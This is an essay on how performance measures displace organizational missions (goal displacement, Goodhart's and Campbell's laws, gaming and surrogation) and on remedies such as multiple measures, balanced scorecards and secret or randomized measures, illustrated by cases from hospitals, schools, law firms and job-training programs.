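# Remedies for measures that displace an organization's mission

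## How measures come to replace a mission

Organizations with a large or distant aim usually track their progress with numbers. A school system tracks test scores, and a hospital network tracks how many days its patients wait for an appointment. The aim itself, stated without numbers, is the organization's mission, and a measure is a number or rating that stands for progress on it. Organizations need measures because missions tend to be vague, or slow or expensive to observe, while budgets and promotions are decided every year.

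Over time, people in an organization may start working to improve a measure instead of to advance the mission. Writers in sociology, economics and program evaluation have described this problem, and the proposed remedies range from adding measures to abandoning measurement. The problem is severe for groups that do AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, because nobody can tell for years whether the research has succeeded.

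### Rules that become ends

Goal displacement is the process by which a procedure or measure replaces the aim behind it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1957), in an essay first published in 1940, traced it to organizations' need for predictable behavior. A large bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, so it offers them careers, salaries and pensions that reward keeping to the rules. To be safe, it instils a stronger devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge for more than its expected load. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake rather than for their purpose, so that, in Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value."

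Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he meant to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. He spent part of that time with Byrd's Antarctic expedition, on a ship under the American flag and at Little America, a base on land that Americans had explored and occupied. The naturalization bureau reasoned that treating Little America as American soil would intrude on an international question. It therefore concluded that Balchen had left the country and failed the residence requirement. The requirement presumably existed to establish a settled tie to the United States, which Balchen clearly had.

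Nothing in the story suggests that an official stood to gain from the ruling. Merton thought it "much too facile" to attribute such conduct to vested interests alone. He argued that officials identify with their way of working, take pride in it, and seldom fully see that it has stopped serving its purpose.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Merton's case concerned a rule. Two later "laws" concern numbers, and people often quote them as if they were the same.

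The first account comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to bring down inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the growth of the money supply. Goodhart (2018) recounts in *Goodhart's law* that each country tended to pick the definition of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the definitions the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant this as a throwaway joke based on limited observation. The wording most people now know is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a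 target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In Britain, Goodhart had helped to estimate a stable link between money, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank of England used the estimate as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and the link broke down within a couple of years. The estimate had been sound under the limits, but acting on it helped to remove them. Goodhart adds a second mechanism. Authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may distort their own conduct or ignore manipulation by the firms they regulate.

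In an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor of the Bank of England reviewed the annual targets for £M3, a broad measure of money consisting largely of sterling bank deposits. Only two of the last six had been met, one of them only after the government raised the target range. Yet inflation had fallen from a peak above 20% to about 3%, with some recent help from cheap imported commodities. Judged by its targets, the policy was failing, although it was achieving its mission fairly well. The Governor attributed much of the divergence to the removal of exchange and lending controls around 1980, which set off new competition between banks and building societies. Because that explanation has little to do with the target itself, the 1980s are weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than the early 1970s.

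The second law comes from Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their programs. In the 1970s he proposed that the more a quantitative measure counts in social decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart had described only how a number stops predicting, and Campbell added that the work itself gets worse.

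Campbell's clearest case is a school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each child gained on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had achieved it. Campbell still thought achievement tests may be quite informative about how a school is doing under normal teaching aimed at general competence.

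Campbell thought measures become corrupted when pay, funding, promotion or public standing depends on them. He compared the vote and the census in Chicago. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census very few, but people trusted the census figures more, and he thought they were right to. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas for a long time hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything political. Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, which is fair and is one reason to look hard at what happened when organizations tried to fix the problem.

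### Gaming and surrogation

The Texarkana contractors knew that teaching the answers was not teaching the subject, while Merton's officials, by his account, mostly did not see that anything had gone wrong. Goal displacement can happen either way, and the difference matters a great deal when choosing a remedy.

Gaming means knowingly raising a measure in ways that do not serve the mission. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* describes a case from 2014. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had set its hospitals a target of seeing patients within 14 days and paid bonuses for prompt appointments, although the hospitals had far more patients than they could handle. Staff in Phoenix falsified waiting-time records, and investigators later found similar conduct at hospitals around the country. The department's secretary resigned.

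Gaming of this kind can harm an organization's work as well as distort its figures. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* studied a large government organization whose staff reported their results strategically to collect larger awards, and found that this practice hurt the organization's true goal.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), a paper in accounting research, defines surrogation as managers' tendency to lose sight of what their measures represent and act as though the measures were the real object. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, in an article summarized by Government Executive, give the example of a company that wants to delight its customers and tracks this with survey scores. Employees come to think that the strategy is to maximize the scores. They believe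 this sincerely, have not falsified anything, and might be puzzled to hear that something is wrong.

Gaming a measure and surrogation, which is sincerely mistaking the measure for the goal, can look identical from outside. In the 1990s the US Passport Office limited how many minutes anyone should stand in line, and its field offices reported that they met the limit. At the New York office, staff were turning away people without appointments at the entrance. The officials may have known they were only leaving people out of the count, or they may have believed that a short line was good service. The reported figures would be the same in both cases. Government Executive lists this story under surrogation, together with the falsified hospital records and a test-cheating scandal in Atlanta's schools, but those other two cases are gaming, because people do not forge a number that they sincerely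 take for the truth.

Attaching stakes to a measure seems to encourage both gaming and surrogation. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, summarizes earlier research as showing that people whose pay depends on an imperfect measure distort their decisions to suit it and also come to believe that it reflects reality better than it does. The distortion is close to gaming, and Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* illustrates it with help-desk technicians who try to close more tickets per shift rather than solve problems quickly and reliably. The mistaken belief is surrogation. The same technician could do both, and it seems plausible that some people who start out gaming a measure later come to believe in it.

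A remedy for cheating may do nothing about surrogation, and a remedy for surrogation may do nothing about cheating. Auditors who compared the hospitals' recorded waiting times with the appointment logs would have caught the false entries, but at the company with the survey scores they would have found every score genuine. Ending the bonuses takes away much of the reason to cheat, but Harris and Tayler hold that "the mere presence of a metric, even absent any compensation" is enough to cause some surrogation. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation among managers who had taken part in selecting the strategy, but that would have been little help in Phoenix, where the staff already understood what a waiting time was. Some remedies may reduce both problems. Bentley found less of each when people could add a written explanation of their choices, even one that nobody could check.

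Gaming is also probably easier to discover than surrogation, because somebody inside always knows about it and may talk. When a whole team has come to see its measure as its mission, nobody on the team knows this has happened, and if asked to review their own progress, they will report on the measure.

### Where the remedies come from

A measure can also fail when nobody games it or mistakes it for the mission. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that height correlates with basketball skill, but that among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Selecting for extreme values of any imperfect measure has the same problem. He adds that no measure can track an incoherent goal, such as that of a committee whose members want incompatible things.

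Manheim's paper also lists design options, which include most of the remedies that organizations have tried. Designers can use several measures instead of one. They can keep a measure secret, randomize its components or weights, or choose it only after the work is over, so that nobody can aim at it in advance. They can bring in human judgment, such as peer ratings. They can limit maximization by setting a standard to reach instead of a score to keep raising. Finally, they can abandon measurement, or use it only to find out what is happening, with no stakes attached to the results.

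Manheim reasoned out the list with examples and did not test the options against one another. He also writes more about how to build a measure than about who should decide. One important remedy gives authority to a program manager, a technical expert who takes a fixed-term post to design a research program, choose its projects and steer them. This changes who decides and makes the measures secondary. Another is the mission review, a scheduled meeting or report that compares the work with the mission and can change the measures or stop the work. Manheim advises setting checkpoints to revisit the measures, which is similar but narrower than reviewing the work.

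### Four questions for any remedy

Most of these remedies sound sensible, so plausibility is not much of a guide. Four questions do more to separate them.

1. Did the mission improve, judged by something other than the rewarded measure? By the contractors' own test, Texarkana was a success. An audit measure can supply a better answer: this is a second measure, without stakes, that checks whether gains on the rewarded one are real. A study that reports only the rewarded measure cannot tell a cure from better gaming.

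2. What did the remedy cost? Money is the smaller part of it. Peer ratings take up working time, and a measure that people learn about only afterwards can strike them as unfair. As Manheim notes, every additional measure also brings the job of working out how people could exploit it.

3. Did it last? People learn. Manheim observes that a new source of data can hold off gaming for a time simply because it is new, so a trial that ends after a few months will tend to flatter whatever it tests. Goodhart's estimate looked stable too, until banks had time to respond to the new rules.

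4. Was it tested on research, or only on routine work? Schools, hospitals and help desks supply much of the evidence, and in those places someone can usually find out fairly soon whether a patient got an appointment or a computer got fixed. Research may take years to show whether it was worth doing. Manheim warns that when outcomes arrive too late for anyone to capture them, the intermediate results may have an unknown relationship to the goal. In that situation the audit measure is partly a guess as well, and a remedy that worked in a clinic because a good check was available may not work in a laboratory that has none.

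## Using several measures instead of one

The most obvious remedy is to use several measures, and people give two reasons for it. First, different measures leave out different things, so a set of them should give a truer picture than any one alone. Second, anyone who wants to cheat has to distort the whole set, which takes more work than distorting one number. The first reason is statistical and holds up well within limits. The second depends on how the organization turns its measures into pay, and simple averaging removes much of the protection.

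### What averaging does to honest error

Suppose a hospital network has n ratings of how well a clinic treats its patients. Each rating equals the truth plus an error. The errors have standard deviation s, roughly the size of a typical error. Any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The network takes the simple average of the ratings, so the error of that average is the average of the n errors.

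The variance of that sum (variance is the standard deviation squared) consists of n terms of s², one per error, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of errors. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When four measures are independent (r = 0), their average has a variance of s²/4 and a typical error of 0.5s, half that of a single measure. When r = 0.5, the variance is 0.625s² and the typical error is 0.79s, so the three extra measures remove only about a fifth of the error. The table gives the typical error of the average as a share of s.

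| Correlation between errors | 1 measure | 2 measures | 4 measures | 10 measures | Unlimited measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

As the number of measures n grows, the variance of their average approaches rs², so at a correlation of r = 0.5 the error stays above about 0.71s however many measures the organization uses. Two independent measures would already bring the error down to that limit. An organization that has three or four similar measures would therefore gain more from adding one that fails for a different reason than from adding another of the same kind.

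I suspect most real sets of measures sit in the lower rows. A patient survey, a phone follow-up and an online rating all come from people who got an appointment, so all three miss anyone still waiting for one. The formula also assumes the errors average out to zero. If every measure overstates the clinic's performance by five points, so does their average.

### Gaming the cheapest measure

The formula assumes that the errors don't depend on how people respond to the measures. Once pay depends on the measures, people can choose which ones to distort, and they will tend to choose the easiest.

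Suppose a help desk's bonus depends on the average of four measures, and every 40 hours spent improving service raises all four by one point. One of them, the number of complaints, is easy to manipulate, and a technician can raise that score by a point in two hours by filing complaints under another heading. Forty hours of refiling would raise that score by 20 points and the average by five, compared with one point for better service. If complaints were the only measure, refiling would bring the full 20 points, so the other three measures reduce the reward for gaming but leave it five times the reward for honest work. With twenty measures, only one of them easy to manipulate, the two rewards would be equal. But each added measure may also be easy to manipulate.

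Andrew Likierman of London Business School argued in 2009 that diversifying metrics helps because "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote him in support of using a slate of measures. Gaming several measures is harder, but a bonus based on their average doesn't require it. Requiring an acceptable result on every measure would force cheaters to game all of them, but it is also hard on honest people. If an honest team passes each of four unrelated tests 90% of the time, it passes all four only 66% of the time, and with seven tests it fails more often than not.

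Sometimes gaming two measures takes no more effort than gaming one. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, describes university teachers who raise grades toward the end of the semester to get better evaluations from their students. If the university measured the pass rate in addition to the evaluations, the higher grades would improve both.

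Averages can also fail without any cheating when an organization uses them to pick the very best candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and works out mathematically what happens to the goal as one selects ever higher scores. The result depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If discrepancies follow the normal bell curve, the measure loses its value extremely slowly. If they follow a power law, in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and there is a limit to how good a candidate can be, harder selection eventually makes the outcome worse.

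When a measure's errors follow a power law, a higher score among the top scorers suggests a worse candidate. If the bar is so high that nobody clears it on merit, a poor candidate needs a bigger error than a good one to get over it. Under a power law, bigger errors also tend to overshoot by more, so the poor candidates who clear the bar tend to do so by a wider margin. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that, in such cases, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 is safe only for picking about the top half of candidates, and even a correlation of 0.99 justifies going no further than the top 14%.

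Averaging several measures reduces ordinary errors, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that the average remains "as heavy-tailed as the heaviest-tailed discrepancy." Suppose five measures give one project 5, 5, 6, 6 and 60, where the 60 is a gross mistake, and give a better project 8 on all five. The worse project has the higher average, 16.4 against 8, but the lower median, 6 against 8. They point to robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme values, as a better way to combine measures than averaging, and the median is the simplest tool of that sort. They also suggest that drawing one measure at random might do a similar job with less effort. The drawback of the median is that it discards an outlier even when that outlier is the only measure that reflects a real problem.

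### Surrogation with one measure or several

None of this shows whether extra measures help people who sincerely mistake a measure for the mission, because those people are not looking for the easiest number to raise. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested this directly in *Lost in Translation*, which preceded their study of managers who help select a strategy.

Choi and colleagues started from attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick: when a question is hard, people tend to answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager who should ask whether customers are delighted asks what the survey score is. They predicted that this substitution would be most common when a manager's pay depends on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less common when it depends on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. A plausible explanation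 is that several measures of the same aim will sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the aim itself.

Choi and colleagues' experiments tested the use of several measures for one aim. Many organizations instead adopt one measure for each of several aims, so a manager can still mistake each measure for its aim. The experiments examined how managers treat the measures, not whether firms do better as a result. Pay itself appears to cause much of the problem. In Akinyele's experiment, 80 online workers stood in for managers, and those on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay, whether the imaginary company's culture was rigid or flexible.

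### Balanced scorecards in use

Companies have widely tried using several measures through the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in 1992. It combines financial results with measures of customer relations, internal processes, and learning and growth. Each division is supposed to choose measures that suit its strategy, so a sales division might track customer satisfaction while a factory tracks quality.

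The formal model in *Performance measure congruity* shows that if a scorecard of several measures is balanced, in a precise sense, the measures direct a worker's effort toward the firm's aim. If the worker also does not mind risk, the firm can get the best possible result. The practical difficulty is that someone has to read the scorecard and turn it into a rating or a bonus.

In *The Balanced Scorecard*, Lipe and Salterio (2000) studied how people read a balanced scorecard. As Taylor (2004) describes the experiment, 58 MBA students each evaluated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company, given each division's strategy, scorecard and targets. Some measures appeared on both scorecards and others were unique to one division. Lipe and Salterio separately varied the divisions' performance on the common and unique measures. The students rated a division more highly when it did well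 on the common measures, but not when it did well on the unique ones.

That result is damaging if it holds up, because the unique measures are the ones that reflect each division's strategy. A company could design a scorecard for each division and still judge them all on the few measures they share, which are usually financial. Students doing a single exercise may behave differently from managers who have known a division for years, and later studies do not all agree. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, reported that both kinds of measure were informative to evaluators. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, confirmed the bias toward common measures but found that evaluators relied more on the strategic measures than on the common ones when they received detailed information about how the measures connected to each unit's strategy. Kang and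 Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, countered the same bias with feedback about the importance of all the measures. The bias therefore seems correctable, but an organization has to keep explaining what each measure is for.

Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) followed a scorecard bonus plan over several years at an international retail bank they call Global Financial Services. The plan let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, supervisors used this freedom to ignore some measures, bring in factors not on the scorecard, and change the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

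The supervisors gave financial measures more weight than nonfinancial ones, and measures with targets more weight than those without. They did not give more weight to the nonfinancial measures that better predicted financial results, although predicting later results is the main reason to have such measures. The bank had adopted many measures, but its supervisors went back to relying mostly on a few familiar ones, much as the MBA students had.

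If an organization publishes fixed weights, employees can see which measure takes the least effort to raise per dollar of bonus. Leaving the weights to supervisors' discretion avoids this but lets favoritism and habit affect bonuses. I don't think any method avoids both problems. The better systems probably leave some judgment to supervisors and require them to explain it, in which case their reliability as judges matters as much as the quality of the measures.

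Broader surveys of firms are mildly encouraging. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that firms that made more use of a broad set of measures than similar competitors had higher stock market returns and were more satisfied with their measurement. Good firms may simply collect more data, so this does not establish that the measures caused the higher returns. Firms that had adopted the balanced scorecard process were also more satisfied, but the process had almost no association with economic performance. Managers' satisfaction with a scorecard is therefore not good evidence that it improves performance.

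Better evidence on cause and effect comes from *Compensation Matters* (Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw, 2013), which uses monthly records from 2005 to 2010 for 431 lawyers at an international law firm with headquarters outside the United States. The firm had paid its team leaders a commission on their own billable hours, the hours they charged to clients, and had trouble getting them to do anything else. It then cut the commission and added a bonus for leadership, based on objective and subjective measures of work such as building the firm's reputation, attracting business, controlling costs and training junior lawyers.

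Leaders' billable hours fell by six a month, or 4%, and their non-billable hours rose by seven, or 35%. They also handed client work down to subordinates, who each billed 12 more hours a month, or 9%, and earned 11% more. The leaders' own take-home pay did not change. The firm made no other organizational changes at the time, so Bartel and colleagues attribute these results to the pay plan. The plan clearly changed what people did, but it is less certain that it served the mission, because non-billable hours are themselves a measure, and a leader can record an hour of mentoring without doing much mentoring. The extra billing by subordinates is harder to dismiss, since clients had to pay for it.

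### Clifford Chance after the billable hour

Likierman's example of diversified measures was Clifford Chance, a large international law firm based in London. In a memo leaked to the press in 2002, six associates (junior lawyers) in its New York office complained that the firm's annual target of 2,420 billable hours was high enough to tempt associates to "pad" clients' bills, according to The Lawyer's *Clifford Chance New York puts pro bono on associates agenda*. Spread over 48 weeks, the target is about 50 billable hours a week, not counting training, administration or lunch.

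The firm dropped the target. MacCallum's *Clifford Chance bins billing targets in bid to boost lawyers* lists the seven criteria that replaced it for judging associates in the US offices: quality of work, client service, integrity, treatment and mentoring of colleagues, and contributions to the community, to diversity and to the firm. Insiders called them the Seven Pillars of Wisdom. Likierman's account and most retellings of it end about there, but the later history is more mixed.

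The formal change lasted in the American offices. Above the Law's *Associate Bonus Watch* (2010) noted that the firm set no hours requirement for its bonus, and Zaretsky (2021), in *Leading Magic Circle Firm Sounds Off On Special Bonuses*, reported that special bonuses still depended on "overall performance" with no apparent link to hours. But the bonus memo in Above the Law's *CLIFFORD CHANCE* (2013) promised to treat pro bono hours as equivalent to billable hours in performance reviews, which suggests that reviewers still considered billable hours.

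Softer criteria brought the same complaint the bank had faced. In Above the Law's *An Update on Clifford Chance* (2008), an anonymous New York source said that most associates had not received their full bonuses, and that one had lost out because partners thought he wasn't friendly enough, although his work was beyond reproach. The firm denied this and said the great majority had received full market bonuses. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, but with an hours target an associate could at least have checked whether he had qualified.

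London took a different approach. Fleming, in *AWARDS*, described a scheme, announced the year after the memo, that rewarded associates for "investment hours" once they had worked at least 100 of them, so the firm was now counting a second kind of hour. According to ABA Journal's *Clifford Chance Drops Billable-Hours Requirement for Associate Bonuses*, until 2010 the London office considered associates for bonuses only if they had billed a set number of hours. It then began weighing hours along with skills, teamwork, client satisfaction and other factors. According to an undated report, The Lawyer's *Clifford Chance prioritises billables in associate bonus review*, the firm has again linked UK bonuses to hours billed.

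By 2019 the firm's leaders thought the problem was still there. Clifford Chance (2019) announced a year-long trial in Dubai and Abu Dhabi that removed utilisation, the share of a lawyer's available hours that clients pay for, from performance assessments. Matthew Layton, the global managing partner, said that the firm had always encouraged a broad range of activities but "the perceived emphasis has remained on utilisation." An insider told RollOnFriday that hours billed far outweighed the many other factors in a bonus. According to Legal Business' *Break the dominance of a single metric*, the trial covered 65 lawyers and dropped a target of 1,800 hours.

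The following year, in Clifford Chance's *How remote working is shaping the future of our firm* (2020), the firm's Middle East managing partner reported more involvement in wider initiatives, better financial performance in the region and overwhelmingly positive feedback from lawyers and clients. This is weak evidence, because he gave no figures, he ran the region that was on trial, and the pandemic had disrupted everyone's working habits. The firm sensibly had lawyers keep recording their time so that it could compare results before and after, but the record no longer set a threshold for pay. To find out whether the original problem had gone away, someone would have to audit bills against the work behind them.

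Hours have a big advantage over the other six or seven criteria. They are exact, they are available every day, they mean the same thing for every lawyer, and clients pay by them. A firm cannot measure an associate's integrity from one day to the next. Even if a firm removes hours from its official list, its partners will still know them. Competitors may also emphasize hours. Bloomberg Law's *A&O Shearman Targets 2,000-Hour Mark for Associate Bonuses* (2024) reported that this rival would require at least 2,000 hours of its US lawyers, with some credit for pro bono work and for "investment hours" such as training.

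### How many measures people can act on

The law firm and bank cases both suggest that an official list can contain many more measures than anyone uses, partly because a long list dilutes the effect of each measure on pay. If a bonus is worth 10% of salary and depends equally on twenty measures, each one is worth half a percent of salary, and few people will change how they work for that. They will work on the easy measures, or on the one they think the boss really cares about.

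Scorecards also seem to work better with experienced managers. Bartel and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Griffith and Neely, in which scorecard-based pay raised profits only where managers were experienced, apparently because newer managers struggled to respond to many measures at once. A long scorecard is therefore a poor substitute for judgment, since only people who already understand the business can use it well.

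Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining several measures into one score, and I think they are right when the goal is to understand what is happening. A single score hides disagreements between the measures, which are often the most useful thing about having several. Pay and funding decisions are harder because someone eventually has to produce one figure, and if the organization has no rule for combining the measures, each supervisor will make up their own rule.

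I think three or four measures per aim is probably about the limit when money is attached to them. The table above shows little gain beyond four when errors move together, and someone has to collect each additional measure, explain it and work out how people might exploit it. The choice of measures matters more than the number. A second measure is more useful than half a dozen that share a source if it comes from different people, is collected in a different way, and staff can't raise it by the same trick. An organization can still collect twenty measures if it keeps most of them out of the bonus formula and uses them to check the few that are in it.

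## Changing, hiding or randomizing the measures

In all the schemes so far, people knew in advance which numbers would count. Other remedies take away some of that knowledge. The reasoning is the same as for an exam, where students who don't know the questions have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 for keeping the content of civil service entrance tests obscure. In 2004 the British academics Bevan and Hood made a similar case for England's National Health Service, where hospitals were gaming a published list of precisely defined measures.

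An organization can replace its measures from time to time, keep them secret, choose them at random after the work is done, or decide afterwards how much each one counts. These approaches differ in what workers know, when they know it, and how they fail.

### Replacing the measures

When an organization periodically replaces its measures, workers know exactly what counts today but not what will count in a year or two. The organization hopes to drop each measure before people have fully learned to game it.

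Measures seem to wear out over time, as the reported numbers lose their connection with actual performance and stop separating good performers from bad ones. Researchers call this the performance paradox. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) lists four causes, drawn from earlier work by Meyer and Gupta. People may become so good at the job that nearly everyone scores well. They may learn which parts of the job count and neglect the others. The organization may replace its poor performers, so that only good ones remain to compare. Or people may ignore differences in performance. Only the neglect of uncounted work is gaming, so a measure can wear out even in an honest organization.

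Changing circumstances can also make a measure misleading. The percentage of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell while they were arresting more offenders and the courts were punishing more of them. This was partly because people were committing more crimes in groups, so each arrest solved fewer cases. Researchers who studied the figures attributed the decline to flaws in the measure rather than to poor police work.

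*Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) gives the most detailed history of an organization revising its measures. It covers US job training for poor people from the early 1980s. More than 620 local centers provided the training, and the Department of Labor gave modest budget increases to centers that beat their targets. The mission was to raise trainees' long-run earnings, but the main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center officially closed their case.

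Under an earlier program, centers could choose the day on which they reported whether a trainee was employed, and some kept unemployed people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. The department therefore required centers to close any case after 90 days without services. Centers responded by closing the cases of employed trainees as soon as training ended and keeping the others open until the trainees found a job or the 90 days ran out. If centers had been required to report on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

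Training centers also timed the closing of cases around the end of the financial year. A center that was far above its target, or too far below to reach it, tended to close the cases of its unemployed trainees before the year ended, while one that was only just above its target kept them open until the next year. The centers that timed cases the most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke think that this timing took staff time away from training.

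In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. It also dropped a measure of cost per job, which had discouraged longer courses. Courty and Marschke then surveyed training centers, and nine of the eleven managers who answered the relevant question said their staff now kept track of trainees until the three months ended. Some centers offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances during that period, or pressed employers to keep people on, but they stopped calling after the thirteenth week. A revision that took effect in 2000 extended the period to six months, compared earnings before and after training, and added a survey of trainees and employers.

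Each revision dealt with a real problem, and Courty and Marschke believe the measures got better. It is much harder to tell whether the training did. A randomized evaluation, the most trustworthy check on earnings, covered only 16 centers, took seven years and cost over $21 million, which made it impractical to repeat after each change. The department was also slow, taking about eight years to abandon measurement on closing day and then leaving the new measures mostly alone for another ten. Gaming may not have been the only reason for the changes, since companies that sold classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure.

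Choosing the measure carefully in advance would not have avoided all this. Even if centers with high employment rates had raised earnings the most at first, Goodhart's law suggests that the link could fail, or even reverse, once money depended on the rate. Marschke and Courty's companion model in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* predicts the same kind of change, so an organization has to try a measure to find out how badly people will game it.

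A fixed schedule would force earlier revisions, but staff who know when a measure expires can exploit it beforehand, much as the centers did at the end of the year. Frequent changes also make it hard to tell whether anything is improving. Van Thiel and Leeuw pass on Meyer and Gupta's advice to use measures that vary but remain comparable, which is difficult. An organization can run the old and new measures side by side for a year to work out how to convert between them, but if gaming has inflated the old scores by 20%, the conversion will carry that inflation forward.

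### Keeping the measures secret

When measures are secret, workers know the organization's mission but not which numbers their managers are watching, and they get clues only when the rewards arrive. This should help with surrogation as well as gaming, since people can't mistake a measure for the mission if they don't know what the measure is. But Manheim points out that secrecy works only if people understand the mission on its own terms. Otherwise, the rewards will look arbitrary to them.

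Secrecy also tends not to last. People compare who got a bonus with what each of them did, and after a few rounds they can guess the formula fairly well. Collecting the data can reveal the measure immediately, because it is hard to hide a test from the people taking it. Managers whose own standing depends on the results have a reason to drop hints. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for a measure that is used once and then changed, as schools do with exam questions, although students who know the usual type of question still have an advantage.

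Some evidence suggests that openness about measures can do harm. The magazine U.S. News published the formula behind its law school rankings, and schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would no longer fully disclose its methods. Ederer and colleagues cite a 2003 study of published report cards on US hospitals and physicians, which found that the report cards led providers to avoid sick patients and left patients worse off. This is a reason not to publish such scores, but the study did not test secret ones, because the report cards created the public stakes at the same time as they revealed the measures.

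In theory, hiding a scoring rule can make scores either more or less accurate. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reviews research on automatic scoring of people who can adapt to the score, such as loan applicants. Researchers in that field define the "price of opacity" as the change in prediction error when people face a hidden rule instead of a published one, and it can be positive or negative. When hiding the rule makes scores less accurate, one likely reason is that honest applicants also don't know what evidence would help their case.

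Employers can also gain from secrecy. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) gives the example of a firm with two divisions that replaces a clear bonus promise to each with one vague promise to everybody. The firm's payoff rises from 5/8 to 1 because employees expect something different from what they will get. The paper also notes that workers who dislike risk put in less effort when the terms are unclear. If an employer repeatedly made vague promises like this, employees would presumably stop believing them.

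An organization can also publish the measure but hide who does the checking. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models a team whose members gather information and whose pay depends partly on whether their findings match those of colleagues on related tasks. When the manager assigns tasks at random and keeps the assignments confidential, members can't work out how likely a colleague is to expose a lack of effort, and the manager can motivate them more cheaply. This is one of the few designs in this area intended for research work, but the result is theoretical, and members of small teams usually know who is working on what.

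### Drawing the measure at random

When an organization randomizes its measures, workers know the full list and the odds, and the organization draws the one that will determine pay after the work is done. Ederer and colleagues analyze when this helps, using a model in which an employer needs a worker to do two tasks and the worker knows better than the employer which task comes more easily.

In a simplified version, a worker has 10 hours to divide between tasks A and B, and can produce 1.2 units of A or 1 unit of B per hour. If the employer pays the same known rate for every unit, an hour on A always earns more, so the worker spends all 10 hours on A.

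Now suppose the employer will toss a coin afterwards and pay for only one task. If the worker spends *a* hours on A, the pay is 1.2*a* when the coin picks A and 10 − *a* when it picks B. For a risk-averse worker, an extra dollar matters more when pay is low, and the square root of pay is a common way to represent this. The worker then chooses *a* to maximize

½√(1.2*a*) + ½√(10 − *a*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.2/*a* = 1/(10 − *a*), so *a* is 12/2.2, or about 5.5 hours. The other 4.5 hours go to B. Working on both tasks insures the worker against an unlucky toss. A risk-neutral worker cares only about average pay, which rises by 0.1 for every hour moved from B to A, so that worker still puts all 10 hours into A.

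Under a known rate of half a dollar per unit, the worker would earn $6 for certain by doing only A. Under the coin toss, at a dollar per unit, pay is about $6.50 or $4.50, and this worker values the gamble as much as a certain $5.50. To leave the worker as well off as under the known rate, the employer must raise the coin-toss rate by 9%, which brings average pay to about $6.05. In return the employer gets about 6.5 units of A and 4.5 of B, instead of 12 of A and none of B, which is worthwhile only if it needs both.

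Paying 20% more for B is simpler, and it is better when the employer knows this worker is quicker at A. But when some workers are quicker at A and others at B, and only they know which, paying more for B leads those who already prefer B to do only B. Letting workers choose between a contract that favors A and one that favors B doesn't help either, because each picks the contract that favors the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of known, fixed rates will get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

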